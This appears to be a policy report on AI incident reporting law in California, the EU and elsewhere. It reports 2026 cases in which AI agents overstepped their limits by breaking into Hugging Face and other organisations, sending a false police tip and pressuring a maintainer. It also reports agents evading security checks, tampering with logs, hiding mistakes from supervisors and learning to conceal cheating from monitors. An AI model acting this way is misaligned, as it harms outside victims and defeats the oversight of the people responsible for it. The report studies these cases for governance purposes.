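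The European duty for high-risk systems also has several aims. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) wrote that reporting makes providers take responsibility for their products, lets authorities correct problems promptly, and builds public trust. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with several aims may need several systems. One could collect voluntary reports for learning, as American aviation does, and another could take complaints from citizens that can lead to an audit.

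### Early warning or a known cause

A short deadline gives earlier warning, but the developer will know less about what went wrong when it reports. Suppose one developer finds a flaw that could cause a $100 million accident at another company, and the chance of that accident is 2 per cent a day until the company is warned. The expected loss is about $6 million if the warning comes after three days and about $26 million if it comes after 15.

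But the developer's explanation is more likely to be wrong after three days than after 15. Suppose the chance of error is 70 per cent after three days and 20 per cent after 15, and that a wrong explanation leads other companies to waste $40 million on the wrong repairs. The expected waste is then $28 million for the early report and $8 million for the later one. The two kinds of loss add up to about $34 million for either deadline.

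The expected loss is much lower, about $14 million, if the developer reports in two stages: a brief warning after three days that names no cause, and an explanation of the cause after 15 days. This assumes that the authority passes the warning on and that other companies can protect themselves cheaply before they know the cause, perhaps by switching off the affected feature.

Europe's code of practice calls for an early report, regular updates and a final analysis of the cause. New York's 72-hour deadline gives the state early warning, but updates are optional, so it may never learn the cause. The state's new office could use its rulemaking power to require updates, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to do the same.

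## How the reporting rules met the AI agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Breakouts by agents from Google, Anthropic and Meta came to light later. California's reporting duty was in force throughout, but Fischer and Presta (2026) concluded in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout had clearly met the duty's definition of a critical safety incident.

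### What happened and who learned of it when

OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test when they entered Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Fischer and Presta describe two other cases, in which an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

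Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two further episodes that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website instead of a practice copy, though the department processed none of them. In the other, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

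In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported that no harm resulted.

| Incident | Developer found out | Victim told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | 19 July; made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 21 July | European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
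| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | About a month before telling Australia | About a month after discovery | Same notice | By 23 September |
| Gemini and three companies | No date given | No date given | No date given | Nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |
| Claude and three organisations | Late July, in a review of past tests | No date given | European Commission, before publication | By 31 July |
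| Claude's visa applications, May and August | No date given | Anthropic told the government itself; no date given | Same notice | October |
| Claude's false police tip, July | Late September | Early October | Same notice | October |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test, July | No date given | No date given | A government body ran the test | By 18 September; fuller account in October |

The delays had different causes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Eight of those ten days passed before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI still did not know it was responsible until it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they no longer worked, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*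 (2026). Anthropic took about two months to find the false tip, then told the Philadelphia police soon afterwards.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A reporting deadline could have shortened that delay, but it would have done little about the slow detection in the other two cases, because the deadlines start only when a developer discovers or suspects an incident.

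It is also hard to say when OpenAI discovered the problem that led to the Hugging Face breach. In late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant the earlier activity was.

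### Why the breach fell outside California's law

In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had compared the facts with the law in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and thought the breach was arguably not reportable.

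Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and the breach injured nobody and caused far less damage than the law counts as a catastrophe. "Loss of control" describes the event well, since the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had told them to do, but that category also requires a death or injury.

The remaining category, deception of the developer, has three conditions. One is that the model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. The condition therefore looks easier to satisfy than it did in July.

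The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to find out whether models would deceive the company or attack a real business. Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was arguably met as well.

The last condition, that the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to apply. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI models raise the possible consequences of misuse, and that a breach with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass injury. But one could also argue that the breach meets the condition, since OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions nobody directed. The law contains no method for measuring the increase in risk, so a developer could defend either answer.

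The developer would also have to decide before the best evidence was available. Counting from 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, but OpenAI and the outside investigators did not publish their reports until 26 August. Arnold and Llerena argue that the duty to report should not depend on a developer already having this kind of information, because incident reports are supposed to produce it.

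If the loss-of-control category did not require an injury, the breach would probably have qualified. Pho reported that Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill. New York and Illinois will use the same definition from January 2027, so it would be just as doubtful whether a similar breach qualified there.

The state eventually acted against OpenAI, but not because of an incident report. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The main facts had been public for weeks by the time he opened the investigation. The lawsuit described earlier followed on 16 November. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to Huo (2026) in *California sues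 OpenAI over hacking risks*.

### Why OpenAI reported to Brussels and whether it had to

OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, so it would have met the code of practice's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches if the duty applied.

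Lawyers dispute whether the duties in Article 55 applied. According to The Next Web, those duties begin when a provider places a model on the European market. OpenAI says that an internal research model, which it never intended to release, drove most of the attack. The argument that the duties had not begun is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI distinguished from the unreleased model.

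The event must also be a serious incident. The breach caused no death or injury and no disruption of critical infrastructure, and Fischer and Presta think it arguably fell outside the rest of the definition too. The Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. A company could therefore follow the text of the Act and conclude that it had nothing to report, while the Commission expected a report within days.

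The AI Act also exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts had questioned that reading in October because the incidents happened during testing.

OpenAI may have had practical reasons to report despite these doubts. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission was days away from gaining the power to impose fines. Reporting an incident that might not qualify would have seemed safer than explaining later why the company had not reported it.

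The Commission's AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In October, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen announced that the office had sent both companies formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to Stanciuc, the office also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

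Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no formal proceedings by 6 December. If it opens them, they might settle whether the law covers models that a company uses only for research.

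OpenAI has filed at least one other European report, about a disused German wiki that its agents took over in the spring to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. The law requires a report "without undue delay", and without that date nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can judge whether the company complied.

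### What came out without a legal duty

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, though it did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its announcement five days later, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident". AI executives soon demanded more detail, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after completing its review. On 28 and 29 July, it added facts to its announcement, including the use of four accounts on other online services.

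OpenAI's full report answered several of the questions that Arnold and Llerena had listed in July. One was whether the company had seen similar behaviour beforehand. It had, and according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report described several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Arnold and Llerena had also asked what incentives the models had. According to The Next Web's account of the report, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed.

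The outside investigation found that the attack involved far more agents than the public had thought. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had believed one or two agents were responsible. METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

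But the investigation was short and took place with OpenAI's consent. Three researchers spent six days at the company, according to the statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report noted. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote that OpenAI had defined as the scope of the incident. The escapes in May and June, which could show why OpenAI did not prevent the attack, therefore received less outside scrutiny.

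If California's reporting duty had applied, the public might not have learned any more. OpenAI's first announcement contained most of the information required on the state's short form, and the form would have been confidential. The duty would have mattered more if OpenAI had preferred to say nothing, because the state would still have received a report and could have started asking questions.

OpenAI had little chance of keeping this breach secret, because the victim had detected it, published an account and contacted the police. A smaller victim might not have noticed. Google told the public about Gemini's break-ins only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It did so after OpenAI's announcement, which is some evidence that one company's published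 failure helps others find theirs, though a confidential filing in California would not have had the same effect.

A narrow reporting trigger can also mislead people who rely on official figures. If the first annual summary from California's emergency office lists no critical safety incidents, a legislator could conclude that little went wrong with AI in 2026.

A duty to report near misses might have given earlier warning. If California had required a report within 15 days of the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May, OpenAI would have had to file by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But the team that saw the activity would still have had to recognise its importance and tell the people responsible for reports. That information did not reach the leaders who needed it, so a legal duty would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to pass warnings on more reliably.

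### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI company to request changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

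The proposal defines a serious incident as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, and the word "could" suggests that a failed attempt might too. Gemini's break-ins might also count, depending on what information was at risk. The visa applications and the false police tip probably would not, because neither exposed anyone's confidential information. The definition would also exclude the deception of a software maintainer in the UK test and an agent that escaped its test environment but threatened only OpenAI's own systems.

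In September OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what people intend. At the same time it disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months, all involving systems still in development. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that agents had invented data, put files on the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them.

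Hidden mistakes of this kind are closer than a break-in to the deception SB 53 covers, but California would still require a report only if they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework can make such cases public earlier. But the company decides which incidents to publish, so readers can't tell how the six compare with those it left out.

### Federal demands and voluntary practices

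The White House's AI task force is called the Super Intelligence Force because the administration calls AI "super intelligence." In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

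No statute or regulation backed that demand. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a reporting system for breaches, hacks and other incidents, but it did not discuss new laws or rules. Companies still have a reason to cooperate, since they sell to the government and may want its goodwill. But a company that waits a month, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, would not necessarily break any federal law.

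The next day, three federal agencies set out voluntary practices for dealing with incidents that occur while developers are training or evaluating AI agents. The three were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the National Security Agency. Hoefer explains that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant action that breaches its operator's limits on the task or weakens human oversight. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company.

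This definition is much wider than California's. It would cover the Hugging Face breach, and probably the first unauthorised internet access in May. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too. The definition excludes cases where an attacker's instructions are the main cause, so a criminal tricking a model into hacking a bank would count as a different kind of incident.

The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one, and they provide channels for companies to report both incidents and near misses. They ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. These practices are voluntary, but a developer that followed them would give officials far more useful information than California's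 form requires.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, examined the gaps on 18 September in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It noted that the public had learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting duties. It recommends that governments:

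- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is running it
- specify which data developers must keep
- test safe harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports
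- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Hugging Face case supports several of these proposals. Hugging Face announced an attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, so better tracing could have brought OpenAI into the response sooner. A duty to keep data would also help, because the agents tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt. The Next Web reported that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents, but a request made after an incident cannot recover records already lost.

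An independent investigation required by law could have covered May and June as well as the week in July that OpenAI chose. But it would take longer and need people with the right skills, who are scarce, as earlier sections showed. GovAI recommends such investigations only for sufficiently serious cases, so someone would have to set another threshold.

### The case for keeping triggers narrow

A wide trigger could produce more reports than officials can use. Arnold and Llerena note METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and developers run many tests. If one in every thousand of the 141,000 runs Anthropic reviewed had contained a reportable act, that review alone would have produced 141 reports. If eight companies did the same, the state would receive 1,128, and an official who spent one working day on each would need about five years to read them.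 Officials might miss the few serious cases among hundreds of minor ones.

Wide triggers can also discourage companies from searching carefully for incidents if every discovery leads to a filing, a legal review and perhaps an investigation. Anthropic learned about its first three break-ins by searching its records. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment, since the company can avoid them by assessing less. They suggest setting minimum requirements for the assessments.

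Reporting during an emergency takes time from the people trying to end it, and a vague duty takes more time because lawyers must first work out whether it applies. A clear threshold, such as a death, avoids much of that work. California's trigger is narrow, but it is unclear because it depends on "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased" risk, which both leave much to interpretation.

Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting is a burden, but argue that the existing state laws require so little that they could cover many more events. The two would require longer, more demanding reports only for narrow categories of events. For incidents like the Hugging Face breach, a company could send a simple notice at once and the details after dealing with the problem. It could combine less urgent events in periodic reports, without naming the company in each one.

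Legislators could also base the trigger on unauthorised access to someone else's computer systems, whether or not anyone suffered harm. Such a rule would cover the attacks on Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the companies that Gemini hacked, without making developers report every model that cheated on a test. It would probably not cover the first internet access in May, when OpenAI still had more than six weeks to prevent the attack.

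## What makes developers report and what is learned from reports

A developer is usually the first to know that a reportable event has happened, and sometimes nobody else knows. It can report the event, or say nothing and hope that nobody finds out.

### When hiding an incident pays

A developer that reports an incident may face an investigation, lawsuits and lost customers, and its report may show rivals how to avoid the same mistake. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes in *Liability Rules and Standards* that information about AI systems can make it easier to sue over harm they cause.

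Hiding the incident costs nothing if it works. If it fails, the developer pays H, which includes most of what a report would have cost, plus any penalty for concealment and the loss of trust. If p is the chance that a hidden incident comes out, hiding costs p × H on average. A developer that considers only money will therefore report when:

R < p × H

Suppose R is $10 million, p is 0.2 and H is $30 million. Hiding the incident costs $6 million on average and reporting it costs $10 million, so the developer hides it. A safe harbour, a promise that the authorities will not use a report to penalise whoever filed it, might cut R to $4 million, making reporting cheaper than hiding. A protected channel for whistleblowers might instead raise p to 0.5. Hiding would then cost $15 million on average, so the developer would report.

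The value of p depends on the kind of incident. A company attacked by a model may investigate, and other outsiders may also discover the attack. AI firms disclosed some of the 2026 breakouts only after independent researchers had found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. When a model deceives its own developer inside the company's network, there may be no outside victim, and p depends almost entirely on the staff. This is the only kind of incident that California requires developers to report before anyone has been harmed. The state relies most on developers' honesty in these cases because it is least likely to detect a lie.

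### Fines for having an incident and fines for hiding one

Suppose a legislature fines developers $5 million for every serious incident. This raises R from $10 million to $15 million. It also raises H from $30 million to $35 million, because a developer must pay the fine if a hidden incident comes out. Since that happens only one time in five, the average cost of hiding rises by just $1 million, to $7 million. Hiding an incident therefore saves the developer $8 million on average, up from $4 million before the fine.

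By contrast, a fine for concealment raises H and leaves R unchanged. In the example, reporting is cheaper only if H exceeds $50 million, so the fine would have to be more than $20 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation raises the average cost of hiding from $6 million to $6.2 million. New York and Illinois can charge $3 million for later violations, which raises it to only $6.6 million. For a large company, even a small fraction of the European Union's maximum fine could change the decision.

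California's law may still have an effect despite these figures. Customers may leave a company that they catch hiding an incident, and the attorney general can bring other claims, as the lawsuit against OpenAI shows. But most of the incentive to report has to come from those risks, because the reporting law's own fine is too small.

Like wide triggers, heavy fines for concealment can discourage developers from looking for incidents, because a developer cannot conceal an incident it never discovered. Suppose an unnoticed incident would cost a developer $20 million if it came out, and the probability of that, p, is 0.2. Not looking then costs the developer $4 million on average. If it investigates and finds the incident, reporting it to avoid the heavy fine costs $10 million, so not looking saves $6 million on average. A fine for concealment therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor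 models and search the records.

### Incidents that models hide from their developers

A developer also cannot report what its monitors miss. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) examines how training can cause monitors to miss more. The paper models AI systems, and its penalties are rewards that a model loses during training, so its results are not evidence about how companies respond to fines.

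In Hochberg's model, an AI agent can work honestly, cheat openly, conceal its cheating so that the monitor catches it less often, or report that it cannot do the task. When training withholds the reward for any cheating that the monitor catches, the agent does better by concealing its cheating than by cheating openly if the drop in its chance of getting caught outweighs the burden of concealment. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of open cheating and 10 per cent of concealed cheating. If an agent that cheated openly in 100 tasks starts to conceal its cheating, the number of alarms falls from 90 to 10, though the agent cheats just as often.

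A developer could then honestly tell a government that incidents had fallen when its models had only become better at avoiding its monitors. Nobody has tested whether Hochberg's conditions hold in large language model training, and the paper's analysis of 266 published training runs did not show that penalties increased concealment.

### What aviation offers people who report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

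The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1976 by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential system for reporting errors and near misses. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run it because the FAA recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before analysing the reports.

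The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* describes two protections for people who report: confidentiality and limited immunity from enforcement. Angel Flight West, a charity that uses volunteer pilots, quotes the immunity's terms. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and meets other conditions. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

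The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The business aviation association NBAA (2012) wrote that, after the first million reports, the system's director, Linda Connell, said it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with producing the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during take-off, landing and other critical parts of a flight.

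Denmark provides a clearer comparison of reporting before and after a change in the law. In 2001 it made aviation incident reports confidential and barred the authorities from punishing people for most of the errors they reported. The same law made it an offence not to report. Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 report by an international group of aviation safety specialists. Denmark lowered R and raised H at the same time, and managers also encouraged controllers to use the system, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed.

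American railways copied the NASA system with much less success. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than railways. Competition discourages developers from sharing information, and trade unions, which helped to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, are almost absent from the AI industry. Collaboration like that between the FAA and the aviation industry might also be risky in AI, where a regulator could become too close to a few powerful companies.

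The protection may matter more to a pilot than to an AI company. Pilots fear losing their licence because they need it to earn a living, and the FAA can remove that fear by itself. A developer may worry more about customers and private lawsuits, which a regulator has less power to control. Individual engineers are closer to the pilot's position. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, dispatchers and technicians, and an AI scheme could likewise take reports directly from the people who test models or watch for security alerts.

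### Collecting near misses

In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses can occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

Fines are a poor way to get developers to report near misses. Suppose a near miss has a 5 per cent chance of coming out and would cost the developer $5 million if it did. Hiding it costs $250,000 on average, so the developer will report it only if reporting costs less than that. It is difficult to raise the chance of discovery when there is no victim, so the remaining option is to make reporting cheap and safe. Wei and Heim say researchers agree at least that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

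### How much goes unreported

Removing the fear of punishment does not always get people to report. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of harmful reactions to medicines, comparing the number that doctors and others had reported with the number that had probably occurred. In the median study, 94 per cent had gone unreported. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85 per cent. If 94 per cent of reactions go unreported, 60 reports would suggest about 1,000 cases.

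A doctor who prescribed a drug correctly has little reason to fear punishment, so these figures are probably due more to lack of time and doubt about whether the drug was the cause. AI incidents raise similar doubts. An engineer may see a strange event without knowing that a law covers it, and the company's lawyers, who know the law, may never hear about it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, advises companies to start by bringing their legal and engineering work together. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's law gives some organisations reasons to avoid reporting, and they want the state to build systems that make reporting less burdensome.

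Legal duties increase reporting. According to Wei and Heim, device manufacturers, which must report, supply an estimated 90 per cent of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database. They also cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average. Kesari suggests the duty may have deterred unsafe practices.

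Companies also exploit gaps in disclosure duties. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this gap. Car makers faced unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over, and they denied that problems were related to safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed.

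Clear definitions are hard to write, however. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). An unclear definition lowers H, because a company that stayed silent can say it read the law differently. In the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, "property" appears to mean physical objects, so a company could argue that stolen data does not count (Institute for Law & AI, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*).

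### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails per use, and what share of the failures somebody reports:

reports = use × failure rate × share reported

Suppose one developer's agents complete ten million tasks in a year, with two incidents per million tasks. The developer finds and reports 90 per cent of the incidents, so it files 18 reports. Another developer's agents complete two million tasks, with ten incidents per million, and it reports 30 per cent of them, so it files six. A newspaper that ranked the companies by number of reports would call the first developer more dangerous, although its agents have a fifth as many incidents per task.

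American road safety data have the same problem. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Its first figures for driver assistance, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months. Tesla reported 273 of them and Honda 90. But many Teslas sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers. The agency also did not know how far drivers had travelled with each system switched on. It warned readers not to use the counts to compare manufacturers.

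California collects better data from companies that test automated vehicles on its roads. They must report their collisions and the miles their vehicles drive, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news stories. The database contained 75 incidents involving automated vehicles over more than ten years. Its reports lagged behind the events by an average of 170 days, and it had no incidents for 57 per cent of months.

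Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models cannot determine the level of risk from such data. They propose that expert panels use the data to place a type of harm in one of six broad phases, such as "rare" or "rapidly expanding", as public health agencies do when case counts are incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists says that news-based collections probably hold only a small fraction of all AI incidents.

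A change in how much a technology is used can sharply change the number of incident reports. Reports to NASA's aviation system fell by 39 per cent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, which NASA (2021) attributed to the collapse in flying during the pandemic. Similarly, the 22-fold growth in reports since the 1970s does not mean that the danger of flying has grown by the same factor.

AI incidents are hard to count because it is often unclear what one incident is. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many copies of a model should count once or many times. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents could be counted as one incident or as several hundred. SB 53 also does not require California's reporting form to include how much the developer used the model, so the state could not calculate an incident rate even if every developer reported every incident.

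### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can raise the chance that a hidden incident comes out. Suppose five of them know about one, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one tells them is 23 per cent. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 10 per cent, the combined chance rises to 41 per cent. In the earlier example, the developer reports once p exceeds one third, so the protection would lead it to report even if no employee came forward.

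SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this, and can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to their directors every quarter.

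These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they exclude a salesperson who saw an alarming message or a contractor who tested the model. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had wanted. California's general labour law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. But much of the conduct in the 2026 breaches was arguably neither illegal under SB 53 nor catastrophic, so an employee who noticed it could not be sure of protection under either law.

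Whistleblower protection is wider in the EU. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which covers contractors and trainees as well as employees, to breaches of the Act. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

### The White House's offer and its price

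The US government changed its approach to AI liability in the autumn of 2026. In October it was threatening developers with legal consequences, which *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described as embracing liability to enforce AI safety. On 12 November its AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for 12 months or possibly longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). An unnamed official told Eastland that the existing standards might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

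It is unclear who would benefit. Eastland wrote that the task force wanted to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents, but the Express Tribune's account of an official statement on the meeting mentions legal protection for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks and weaknesses. It adds that a 2015 law protecting companies that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

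A recommendation to federal agencies also does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so reporting could still lead to other costs. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. If federal penalties made up $2 million of the $10 million cost of reporting in the earlier example, removing them would lower R to $8 million, still more than the $6 million cost of hiding. The time limit weakens the offer further, because a company may fear that an agency will use its report after the 12 months end.

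The main argument against a generous safe harbour is that it weakens accountability. People harmed by an incident may want the company penalised as well as lessons learned, and a company that expects forgiveness has less reason to be careful. In the decision model, an incident costs the developer an average of $6 million before the safe harbour, when the developer hides it, and $4 million afterwards, when the developer reports it. Suppose a safety measure costs $500,000 and lowers the chance of an incident by ten percentage points. It saves the developer $600,000 before the safe harbour but only $400,000 afterwards, so the developer stops buying it.

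A whistleblower channel avoids this trade-off. It raises the average cost of an incident from $6 million to $10 million, which makes the same measure worth $1 million to the developer. This is a reason to try raising p before lowering R, at least for serious incidents. A safe harbour may still be worthwhile if the reports prevent enough accidents at other companies.

Legislators can also limit immunity. Aviation's immunity excludes deliberate violations. The RISE Act, a bill in the US Senate, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models and known failures. A developer would lose that shield if it acted recklessly or missed a 30-day deadline for updates, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A reporting law could protect a prompt and honest report while leaving the company liable for the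 harm itself. Such a rule would reduce R by less than full immunity would, but victims could still sue.

### From a report to a lesson

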